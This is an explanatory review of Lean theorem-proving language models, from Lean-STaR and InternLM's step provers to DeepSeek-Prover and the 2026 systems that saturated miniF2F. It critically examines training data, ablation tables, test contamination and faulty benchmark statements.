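Lin and colleagues measured each stage of training on the Plus model with parallel sampling. The percentages imply the problem counts in brackets.

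| Training added to Plus | 32 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.9% (100) | 42.2% (103) |
| Tactics | 41.3% (101) | 43.4% (106) |
| Tactics, then thoughts | 43.4% (106) | 45.5% (111) |
| Tactics, thoughts and expert iteration | 45.4% (111) | 46.3% (113) |
| Tactics and expert iteration, no thoughts | 43.0% (105) | – |

Tuning on Mathlib tactics alone made almost no difference. At 32 attempts, the model trained with thoughts solved five more problems than the one tuned on tactics alone, and six more when both also went through expert iteration, so the benefit of thoughts doesn't depend on that stage. At 64 attempts, the full method solved seven more problems than tactic tuning. These differences are small, and part of the benefit may come from knowledge in GPT-4o's explanations. The budgets also count tactics but not the extra computing time needed to generate the thoughts.

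The gain from expert iteration is less certain. Lin and colleagues tried continuing to train the thought model on its own proofs, and also tried mixing those proofs with GPT-4's examples and training from the tactic model again. Plus solved 111 problems after continued training and 107 after mixed training, compared with 106 before expert iteration. On the older model, mixed training did better. The main results use the method that scored higher for each model, which makes the gain look more dependable than it is.

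Starting from the older InternLM2-Math, Lean-STaR reached 34.8% with 32 attempts per problem and 36.1% with 64. In these runs, the full method proved only two more problems than tactic tuning when each had a single attempt per problem, but 14 more when each had 64. Lin and colleagues conclude that thoughts make the attempts more varied, so repeated sampling finds more proofs.

### Lean Workbook

Lean-STaR trained on Mathlib theorems, which are mostly general results rather than competition problems. Ying and colleagues built Lean Workbook to supply competition problems in Lean. They collected about 1.09 million questions from an online forum for contest mathematics and removed those that were badly stated or unsuitable for Lean. Their model translated the remaining 327,870 into Lean statements, of which 205,079 compiled.

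A statement can compile and still have the wrong meaning. The translator therefore turned each one back into English, and a general language model checked whether the result matched the original question. Only 57,231 statements passed. Over six rounds, the team added 341 examples to the translator's training data, many of them corrected by national olympiad prizewinners.

The reported accuracy of the final set is 93.5%, but this weighted average is based mostly on 30 manually checked problems from the three largest categories. Some errors persisted, and the translator often wrote a cube root as `(a*b*c)^(1/3)`. Lean evaluates `1/3` here as whole-number division, which gives 0, so the expression always equals 1. The translator avoided this kind of mistake only about half the time.

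Plus wrote 1,024 whole proofs for each problem and solved 4,898 of the problems, or 8.6%. Its much higher score on miniF2F suggests that the forum problems were harder, though faulty translations probably account for some of the failures.

### LEAN-GitHub and InternLM2-StepProver

In July 2024 the team added a second source of data, proofs published on GitHub outside Mathlib. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LEAN-GitHub*, found 237 Lean 4 repositories and discarded 90 that used outdated versions of the language. Only 61 of the other 147 compiled without changes. Many contained loose files outside any proper project, and Lean's standard build tool stops building a whole project when one part fails. The team therefore ran the compiler directly on individual files and adapted LeanDojo to extract the proof states. The resulting dataset has 28,597 theorems with 218,866 tactics, on subjects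 from logic to olympiad problems.

Wu and colleagues made InternLM2-StepProver by training the 7-billion-parameter Plus model on these proofs, Mathlib and a private set of synthetic theorems. It writes tactics without writing thoughts first, and uses best-first search.

They also removed a source of waste in the search. Tactics such as `intro` let the prover choose a name for a new hypothesis, so two tactics can lead to the same state with different labels:

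```
h : x = 2             hx : x = 2
⊢ x + 1 = 3           ⊢ x + 1 = 3
```

An ordinary search would treat these as two states and expand both. Wu and colleagues modified Lean to rename hypotheses by their internal storage order, which makes the two texts identical and lets the program merge them. In long searches, more than half of the states had been duplicates. The team published no results without merging, so the effect of merging on the score is unknown.

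StepProver proved 48.8% of the test set with one search of 100 expansions and 32 tactics per state, and 54.5% with 64 searches. The second result beat the 52.0% cumulative score that DeepSeek-Prover-V1 had reached in May. The 64 searches could try at most 204,800 tactics per problem, about a fortieth of the maximum for HyperTree Proof Search, which scored 41.0%.

StepProver also proved three olympiad problems in miniF2F, while Lean-STaR had proved none of the 20 in the test set. One is an inequality between the sides *a*, *b* and *c* of a triangle. StepProver first proved four facts, such as 0 ≤ (*a* − *b*)²(*a* + *b* − *c*), and then passed them to `nlinarith`, which finished the proof.

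#### Which data made the difference?

Wu and colleagues' comparison of training sets suggests that the synthetic theorems helped more than the GitHub dataset, although they present the results as evidence for the GitHub dataset. All scores in the table are for one search per problem. ProofNet is the set of undergraduate exercises on which ReProver's retrieval had helped.

| Training data added to Plus | Tokens | miniF2F-test | miniF2F validation | ProofNet |
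|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 0.131 billion | 37.3% (91) | 44.3% | 15.1% |
| Mathlib and GitHub | 0.269 billion | 41.0% (100) | 44.3% | 16.2% |
| Mathlib and synthetic | 1.286 billion | 46.7% (114) | 58.2% | 17.0% |
| All three | 1.424 billion | 48.8% (119) | 59.8% | 18.1% |

Training on synthetic theorems let the Mathlib model solve 23 more test problems, and the model that also had GitHub data solve 19 more. The GitHub proofs added nine problems without the synthetic data and five with it. After 64 searches they added only three, since the model without them reached 53.2%. On the validation set, adding them to Mathlib alone brought no improvement. There was about eight times as much synthetic data as GitHub data, so the two weren't compared at equal volume. On ProofNet, which is less like a competition, the GitHub proofs helped by about one point with or without the synthetic data.

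Plus had scored 43.4% before this training. Tuning on Mathlib alone lowered its score by 15 problems, and adding the GitHub proofs still left it six problems below its original score. If the original test used 1,000 expansions, its longer search may explain part of the drop. Tuning on a narrower set of proofs may also have weakened Plus's existing skills. Only the models trained with synthetic data improved on Plus.

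Other researchers cannot fully check StepProver's result. InternLM (2024) describes the model as tuned on LEAN-GitHub and Lean Workbook, but the released Lean Workbook contains only 29 million tokens. The synthetic data in the experiment came to about 1.16 billion tokens and also included equations and inequalities generated by fixed rules. Some of the training data may also resemble the test problems, since Lean Workbook draws on a contest forum and miniF2F takes many of its problems from contests.

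### InternLM2.5-StepProver

The team's next prover, InternLM2.5-StepProver, reached 65.9% in October 2024. It adds a critic, a second model that estimates how promising each proof state is. Unlike summed log-probabilities, the critic can give a high score to a deep state that looks close to a solution, and searches that used it found deeper proofs.

The team also ran expert iteration on a far larger scale, using more than 20,000 CPU-days on Lean Workbook problems. The prover tried to disprove statements as well as prove them, which helps when a translated statement is false. Only 1.5% of the CPU time, or about 300 CPU-days, went into attempts that ended in a proof or a disproof. Along with the model, InternLM released about 14,000 proofs of Lean Workbook problems, up from 4,898 in June.

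The team reported a log-linear relation between computing time and the number of problems solved, which is usually read to mean that each doubling of the time adds roughly the same number of solved problems. If one doubling takes 1,000 CPU-days, the next takes 2,000 for a similar gain. *BFS-Prover-V2* describes a later step prover designed to get past such plateaus. It filters the training data tactic by tactic, retrains the model periodically, and adds a planner to guide the search.

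## How did DeepSeek-Prover-V1 reach 46% to 52% by writing whole proofs?

The InternLM step provers and Lean-STaR ran Lean after every tactic. In May 2024, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek passed Meta's 41.0% with DeepSeek-Prover-V1, which writes whole proofs and is never given a proof state. It proved 46.3% of the miniF2F test set with 64 attempts per problem. Like the best InternLM provers, it has 7 billion parameters. DeepSeek generated nearly all of the model's Lean training data by machine.

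### From web problems to Lean proofs

Xin and colleagues scraped 869,659 problems from websites with high-school and undergraduate exercises, exams and competitions. They focused on algebra and number theory, where problems tend to have explicit conditions and a definite goal.

The researchers started with DeepSeekMath-Base, which had been trained on 120 billion tokens of mathematics but was poor at writing Lean statements. They used a dataset of Mathlib's formal statements that GPT-4 had translated into English, and trained the model to translate the English versions back into Lean. When the model then translated a scraped problem, the prompt included the answer, so the Lean statement needed only a proof. Most miniF2F statements also need only a proof.

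Many of the translations were too simple, so the team had the model explain each one's Lean code in English and then grade it from "excellent" to "poor". They dropped everything rated "fair" or "poor". The grading criteria were relevance to current research, depth, links to other fields, the needs of the Lean community, and innovation. These are odd criteria for school exercises, and none of them covers whether the translation matches the original problem, which Lean Workbook's filter did check.

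The next filter removed statements with contradictory hypotheses, such as this one:

```
example (θ : ℝ)
    (h₀ : ∀ z : ℂ, z ^ 2 = -1 ∧ z ^ 3 = -1 ∧ z ^ 6 = 1)
    (h₁ : Real.tan θ = 2 * Real.sqrt 3) :
    θ = 5 * Real.pi / 3
```

Under the hypothesis `h₀`, every complex number has a square of −1, which is false for the number 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean would accept a proof that θ is 5π/3, although the tangent of 5π/3 is −√3, not 2√3. To catch such cases, the team had the model try to prove `False` from the same hypotheses, and discarded the statement if it succeeded. Here the single line `simpa using h₀ 1` is enough, because it substitutes 1 for *z* and simplifies the result to a contradiction.

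The filter can't catch an impossible condition inside the conclusion. One translation that Xin and colleagues present as a good example concerns *f*(*x*) = *x*³ − *ax* − 1. It states that if every *x* with *f*(*x*) ≤ 0 is below −1 or above 1, then *a* = 3. But *f*(0) = −1, and 0 is in neither range, so the condition never holds and the statement is true for every *a*. Because the condition is in the conclusion, the hypotheses are consistent and `False` doesn't follow from them. The English problem has the same fault.

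The team estimated that at least 20% of the 712,073 statements left after the two filters were still incorrect. Corrected statements could also be wrong. One scraped problem says that a determinant *D*, with first row *a*, *b*, *c* and the other two rows fixed, satisfies *D*² = 154. Xin and colleagues offer a corrected Lean version for all nonzero *a*, *b* and *c*, but it is false when all three are 1, because *D* is then 13 and *D*² is 169.

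A prover can use up all its attempts on a false statement. DeepSeek therefore searched for proofs of the statement and its negation at the same time, and stopped both searches as soon as either produced a proof. If the limit is 1,000 attempts and the model can prove the negation of a false statement once in ten tries, the search ends after about ten attempts on each side. For a true statement, the attempts on the negation are wasted, but they at most double the total number of attempts.

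As Xin and colleagues describe the method, the second search keeps the hypotheses and negates only the conclusion. Neither search can therefore settle a statement that holds for some values and fails for others. For example, neither *x* > 1 nor its negation can be proved from *x* > 0 alone.

The team added accepted proofs of both kinds to the training data and retrained the model. The retrained model then translated, filtered and proved again, and the team repeated this form of expert iteration until the gains became marginal.

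### Eight million training items

The final dataset has 8,066,621 items, about 11 for every statement that passed the filters. Xin and colleagues describe it as 8 million statements with proofs and do not explain how 712,073 statements grew to that number. Some of the growth came from repetition, since each round could produce new translations and new proofs. But five rounds with one proof per statement would give at most 3.6 million items, so the dataset must include several proofs of many statements, or far more statements than the published count.

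DeepSeek released the model's weights and a synthetic dataset. The model card does not give the dataset's size, so it doesn't show whether all 8 million items are public.

### The scores and their budgets

| Whole proofs per problem | miniF2F-test | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (greedy) | 30.0% | about 73 |
| 64 | 46.3% | 113 |
| 128 | 46.3% | 113 |
| 8,192 | 48.8% | 119 |
| 65,536 | 50.0% | 122 |
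| Cumulative, no stated budget | 52.0% | 127 |

Greedy generation always takes the most likely next token, so it yields only one proof per problem. With that one proof, DeepSeek-Prover-V1 did about as well as InternLM2-Math's search, which could try up to 3,200 tactics and scored 30.3%.

Most of the gain from repeated sampling came from the first 64 samples, which solved about 40 more problems than greedy decoding. Increasing the number of samples 1,024-fold, from 64 to 65,536, solved only nine more.

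Training made a bigger difference. With 128 whole-proof attempts per problem, DeepSeekMath-Base proved 67 problems and the finished prover proved 113. GPT-4-turbo proved 56 with 64 attempts per problem.

Xin and colleagues never define "cumulative", but the 52.0%, like Meta's cumulative score, probably pools several runs or models. DeepSeek later reported 50.0% instead, both in the results table on its model card and in the abstract of a later conference version, *Advancing Theorem Proving in LLMs through Large-Scale Synthetic Data*. The 50.0% figure is better for comparisons with other provers because its sampling budget is known.

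### Which parts of the data helped?

DeepSeek tested its training data by fine-tuning separate models and giving each 128 attempts per problem.

| Training data | miniF2F-test | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| None (DeepSeekMath-Base) | 27.5% | 67 |
| Mathlib | 31.2% | 76 |
| Machine-translated, low grades | 38.1% | 93 |
| Machine-translated, high grades | 42.6% | 104 |

The two graded sets were equal in size, so the 11-problem difference between them is good evidence that the grading step helped. Training on even the low-graded statements worked much better than training on Mathlib, probably because exercises and contest problems are closer to miniF2F than Mathlib's general theorems are.

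The direct comparison with Mathlib is harder to interpret because the datasets differ in size. Xin and colleagues list 3.108 billion tokens of machine-translated data alongside the 42.6% score, 13 times the amount of Mathlib data. Another of their experiments varied the dataset's size, which helps separate the effect of volume from that of content.

| Training items | Validation set | Test set | Test problems added |
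|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22.95% (56) | 24.18% (59) | – |
| 10,000 | 32.79% (80) | 31.97% (78) | 19 |
| 100,000 | 36.07% (88) | 37.70% (92) | 14 |
| 1,000,000 | 39.34% (96) | 38.11% (93) | 1 |
| 8,066,621 | 42.62% (104) | 40.16% (98) | 5 |

If the 3.108 billion tokens are the full dataset, an item averages about 385 tokens. The 100,000-item sample then has about 39 million tokens, a sixth as many as the Mathlib data. The model trained on the sample still solved 16 more problems, so the content of the data mattered as well as the volume. The sample had one advantage, because its proofs could come from any round, including those run with the improved model.

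Xin and colleagues say that performance rises in proportion to exponential growth in the dataset, so each tenfold increase should add about the same number of solved problems. The validation results fit this fairly well after the first step, with each of the next three steps adding eight problems. The test results do not fit, because going from 100,000 to a million items added only one problem, which is within the normal variation between runs. More data never lowered the score, but most of the benefit on the test set came from the first 100,000 items.

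The tables also give different scores for the full dataset. With 128 attempts, the test score is 40.16% (98 problems) in the size experiment, 42.6% (104) in the comparison with Mathlib, and 46.3% (113) for the finished model. This 15-problem spread is larger than the six-problem gain from increasing the dataset from 100,000 to 8 million items. Differences in training might explain the spread, since the finished model went through several rounds, but Xin and colleagues don't discuss it.

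They also report the model's score after each round:

| Round | Validation set | Test set | Difference in problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38.1% (93) | 34.0% (83) | 10 |
| 1 | 45.1% (110) | 39.3% (96) | 14 |
| 2 | 49.2% (120) | 41.4% (101) | 19 |
| 3 | 54.5% (133) | 45.1% (110) | 23 |
| 4 | 59.4% (145) | 46.3% (113) | 32 |

Four further rounds increased the number of solved test problems by 30. Each round brought more data and a better model to generate it, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of repetition. The paper reports no experiment on the `False` filter or the parallel search for negations.

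### Could the model have trained on the test problems?

DeepSeek scraped its problems from the kind of public source that miniF2F draws on, and Xin and colleagues report no check for test problems among them. DeepSeek could therefore have scraped a well-known contest question in English, translated it into a Lean statement much like the one in the benchmark, and trained the model on it with a proof. The model could also have seen published Lean proofs of test problems. *miniCTX* (2024) counts at least 84 test problems with full solutions on GitHub.

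Later teams did filter their training data for benchmark overlap. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *daVinci-Prover*, took a training collection built partly on contest-forum problems and removed duplicates and problems that overlapped with their benchmarks. This filtering cut 0.034% of the text, or about 11.5 million tokens. Even such a small share could have a large effect on miniF2F scores, because the test has only 244 problems.

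DeepSeek's grading step also used validation problems as examples of good statements, so it may have favored data that resembled the benchmark. The prover solved 32 more validation problems than test problems, a difference that had grown in every round. Most of this difference probably arises because the validation set is easier for a strong prover rather than because of the grading step, since InternLM2-StepProver solved 27 more validation problems than test problems and OpenAI's curriculum-trained prover about 26 more. These comparisons don't show how many test problems were in the training data, which remains unknown.

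### Five olympiad shortlist problems

DeepSeek also tested the prover on FIMO, a set of about 150 formal problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist. The prover solved four with 100 attempts per problem and a fifth with 4,096, while GPT-4 solved none.

Xin and colleagues print two of these proofs, and both depend on faulty benchmark statements. In a 2009 problem, the hypothesis is that for all positive integers *x* and *y*, *x* and two values of a function are the sides of a proper triangle. The Lean version also allows *x* = 0. If one side were 0, each of the other two would have to be longer than the other, so the hypothesis is contradictory. The `False` filter was meant to remove such statements from the training data.

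The second problem, from 2016, asks for a fraction *a*/*b* between √*n* and √(*n* + 1), with *b* at most √*n* + 1. For *n* = 2, a correct answer is 3/2. The Lean version rounds both roots and the fraction down to whole numbers, so it also accepts 1/1. The prover took the rounded root of *n* for *a* and 1 for *b*, which satisfies the Lean version for every *n*. At most three of the five results can be evidence that the model solves shortlist problems.

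### DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5

Three months later, Xin, Ren and colleagues (2024) reported 63.5% in *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*. They kept the synthetic theorems and the 7-billion-parameter size but changed most of the rest.

DeepSeek-Prover-V1 often relied on powerful automatic tactics to solve problems by brute force. For the new version, a larger DeepSeek model added English reasoning to the training proofs as comments, with a full solution at the start and explanations before individual tactics. The team also trained the model further on formal languages and added other theorems to the training data, including the miniF2F validation set.

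The team then trained the model with reinforcement learning on about 4,500 theorems. The model wrote 32 attempted proofs of each theorem, and each attempt received a reward of 1 if Lean accepted it and 0 if not. Training favored attempts that scored higher than others in their group. If all 32 succeed or all 32 fail, the rewards are identical and the model can't learn from comparing them, so the team chose theorems that the model could prove only some of the time.

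The new version also brought back search. The model still writes a whole proof, but when Lean finds an error, the program keeps only the part before it and adds the current proof state as a comment. The model can then continue from that point or from an earlier one. This combines whole-proof generation with the feedback that step provers get.

To choose where to continue, the program gives a continuation a reward of 1 if it reaches at least one new proof state and 0 otherwise. The basic selection rule is to take the option with the highest value of

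*W* / *N* + √(2 ln *T* / *N*)

where *N* is the number of times the program has tried the option, *W* is the reward it has earned, and *T* is the number of tries across all options at that point. Suppose one branch has earned 4 in 8 tries and another has earned 1 in 2. Both average 0.5, but the first scores 0.5 + 0.76 = 1.26 and the second scores 0.5 + 1.52 = 2.02, so the search tries the less explored branch. The actual program also gives older results less weight, because new states become harder to find.

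With 102,400 generated proofs per problem, the fine-tuned model solved 140 test problems. Reinforcement learning raised this to 147, and adding search raised it to 153. Doubling the number of proofs and mixing two kinds of prompt brought the total to 155, or 63.5%. The first version had solved 122 with 65,536 proofs per problem. Most of the improvement came before reinforcement learning and search, though the larger number of proofs may account for a little of it.

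### miniF2F scores in 2025 and 2026

The best miniF2F-test score is now 100%. Chung, Cai and colleagues (2026) reported it that June in *Goedel-Architect* and believe their system was the first to prove all 244 problems. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5*, which the company dates to June 30, 2026, also reached 100%, on both the test and validation sets.

| System | Date | Budget per problem | miniF2F-test |
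|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1 | May 2024 | 65,536 whole proofs | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | August 2024 | 204,800 generations with search | 63.5% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | April 2025 | 8,192 attempts | 88.9% |
| Seed-Prover | July 2025 | no fixed total | 99.6% |
| Goedel-Architect | June 2026 | one plan, refined up to 8 times | 99.2% |
| Goedel-Architect with English proofs | June 2026 | extra plans for the last two problems | 100% |

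The 2025 figures come from a survey by Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), *From Solvers to Research*. A perfect score also implies that the benchmark had been repaired, because 13 test statements in the copy that Ospanov and colleagues checked were impossible to prove.

Goedel-Architect first writes a plan, a network of definitions and lemmas that lead to the theorem. A general-purpose DeepSeek model then tries to prove all the lemmas in parallel, with access to Lean and a Mathlib search tool. When the model fails on a lemma, the system revises the plan and keeps the proofs it already has. One plan was enough for each of 242 of the 244 problems. For the other two, the team supplied English proofs from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and tried several plans.

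Later systems still try to prove negations. In Goedel-Architect, the prover can return a proof that a lemma is false, and the system then repairs or drops the lemma. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes a prover that tries to prove or refute every statement, and cites DeepSeek-Prover's parallel disproofs as earlier work. Later provers also trained on machine-translated problems. One example is Goedel-Prover-SFT, which reached 64.7% in February 2025.

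Writing each proof in one pass without feedback has held up less well. Zhu and colleagues report that LongCat-Flash-Prover, with 32 attempts per problem, scored 84.4% with plain whole proofs, 90.2% when it could use tools, and 93.9% when it also sketched the proof first. Specialized training is no longer essential either. Ganguly and colleagues' prover runs on an unmodified Anthropic model, Fable 5, and solved 669 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a harder benchmark based on an undergraduate competition.

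miniF2F can still distinguish between small models, or between models run on tight budgets, but not between the leading systems. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) compares four provers with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and all four solved the same 83.2% of the test set. Half of the problems that none of them solved were olympiad problems. In November 2026, Zhu and colleagues tested five models with the same tools and eight attempts. The models scored between 92.6% and 95.9% on miniF2F, a difference of eight problems, and between 22.3% and 39.7% on PutnamBench.

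PutnamBench also has little room left to measure progress, since Logical Intelligence's Aleph prover had solved all 672 problems by August 2026. Ganguly and colleagues built a new test from statements about translated computer programs, and their prover proved 52.7% of a sample of 2,000 statements within 30 minutes each.

A score near 50% on miniF2F no longer requires a large pretrained model. In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) built a step-by-step prover from scratch with modest computing resources and released all its data and code. The prover solved 50.8% of the test set with 16 attempts per problem.
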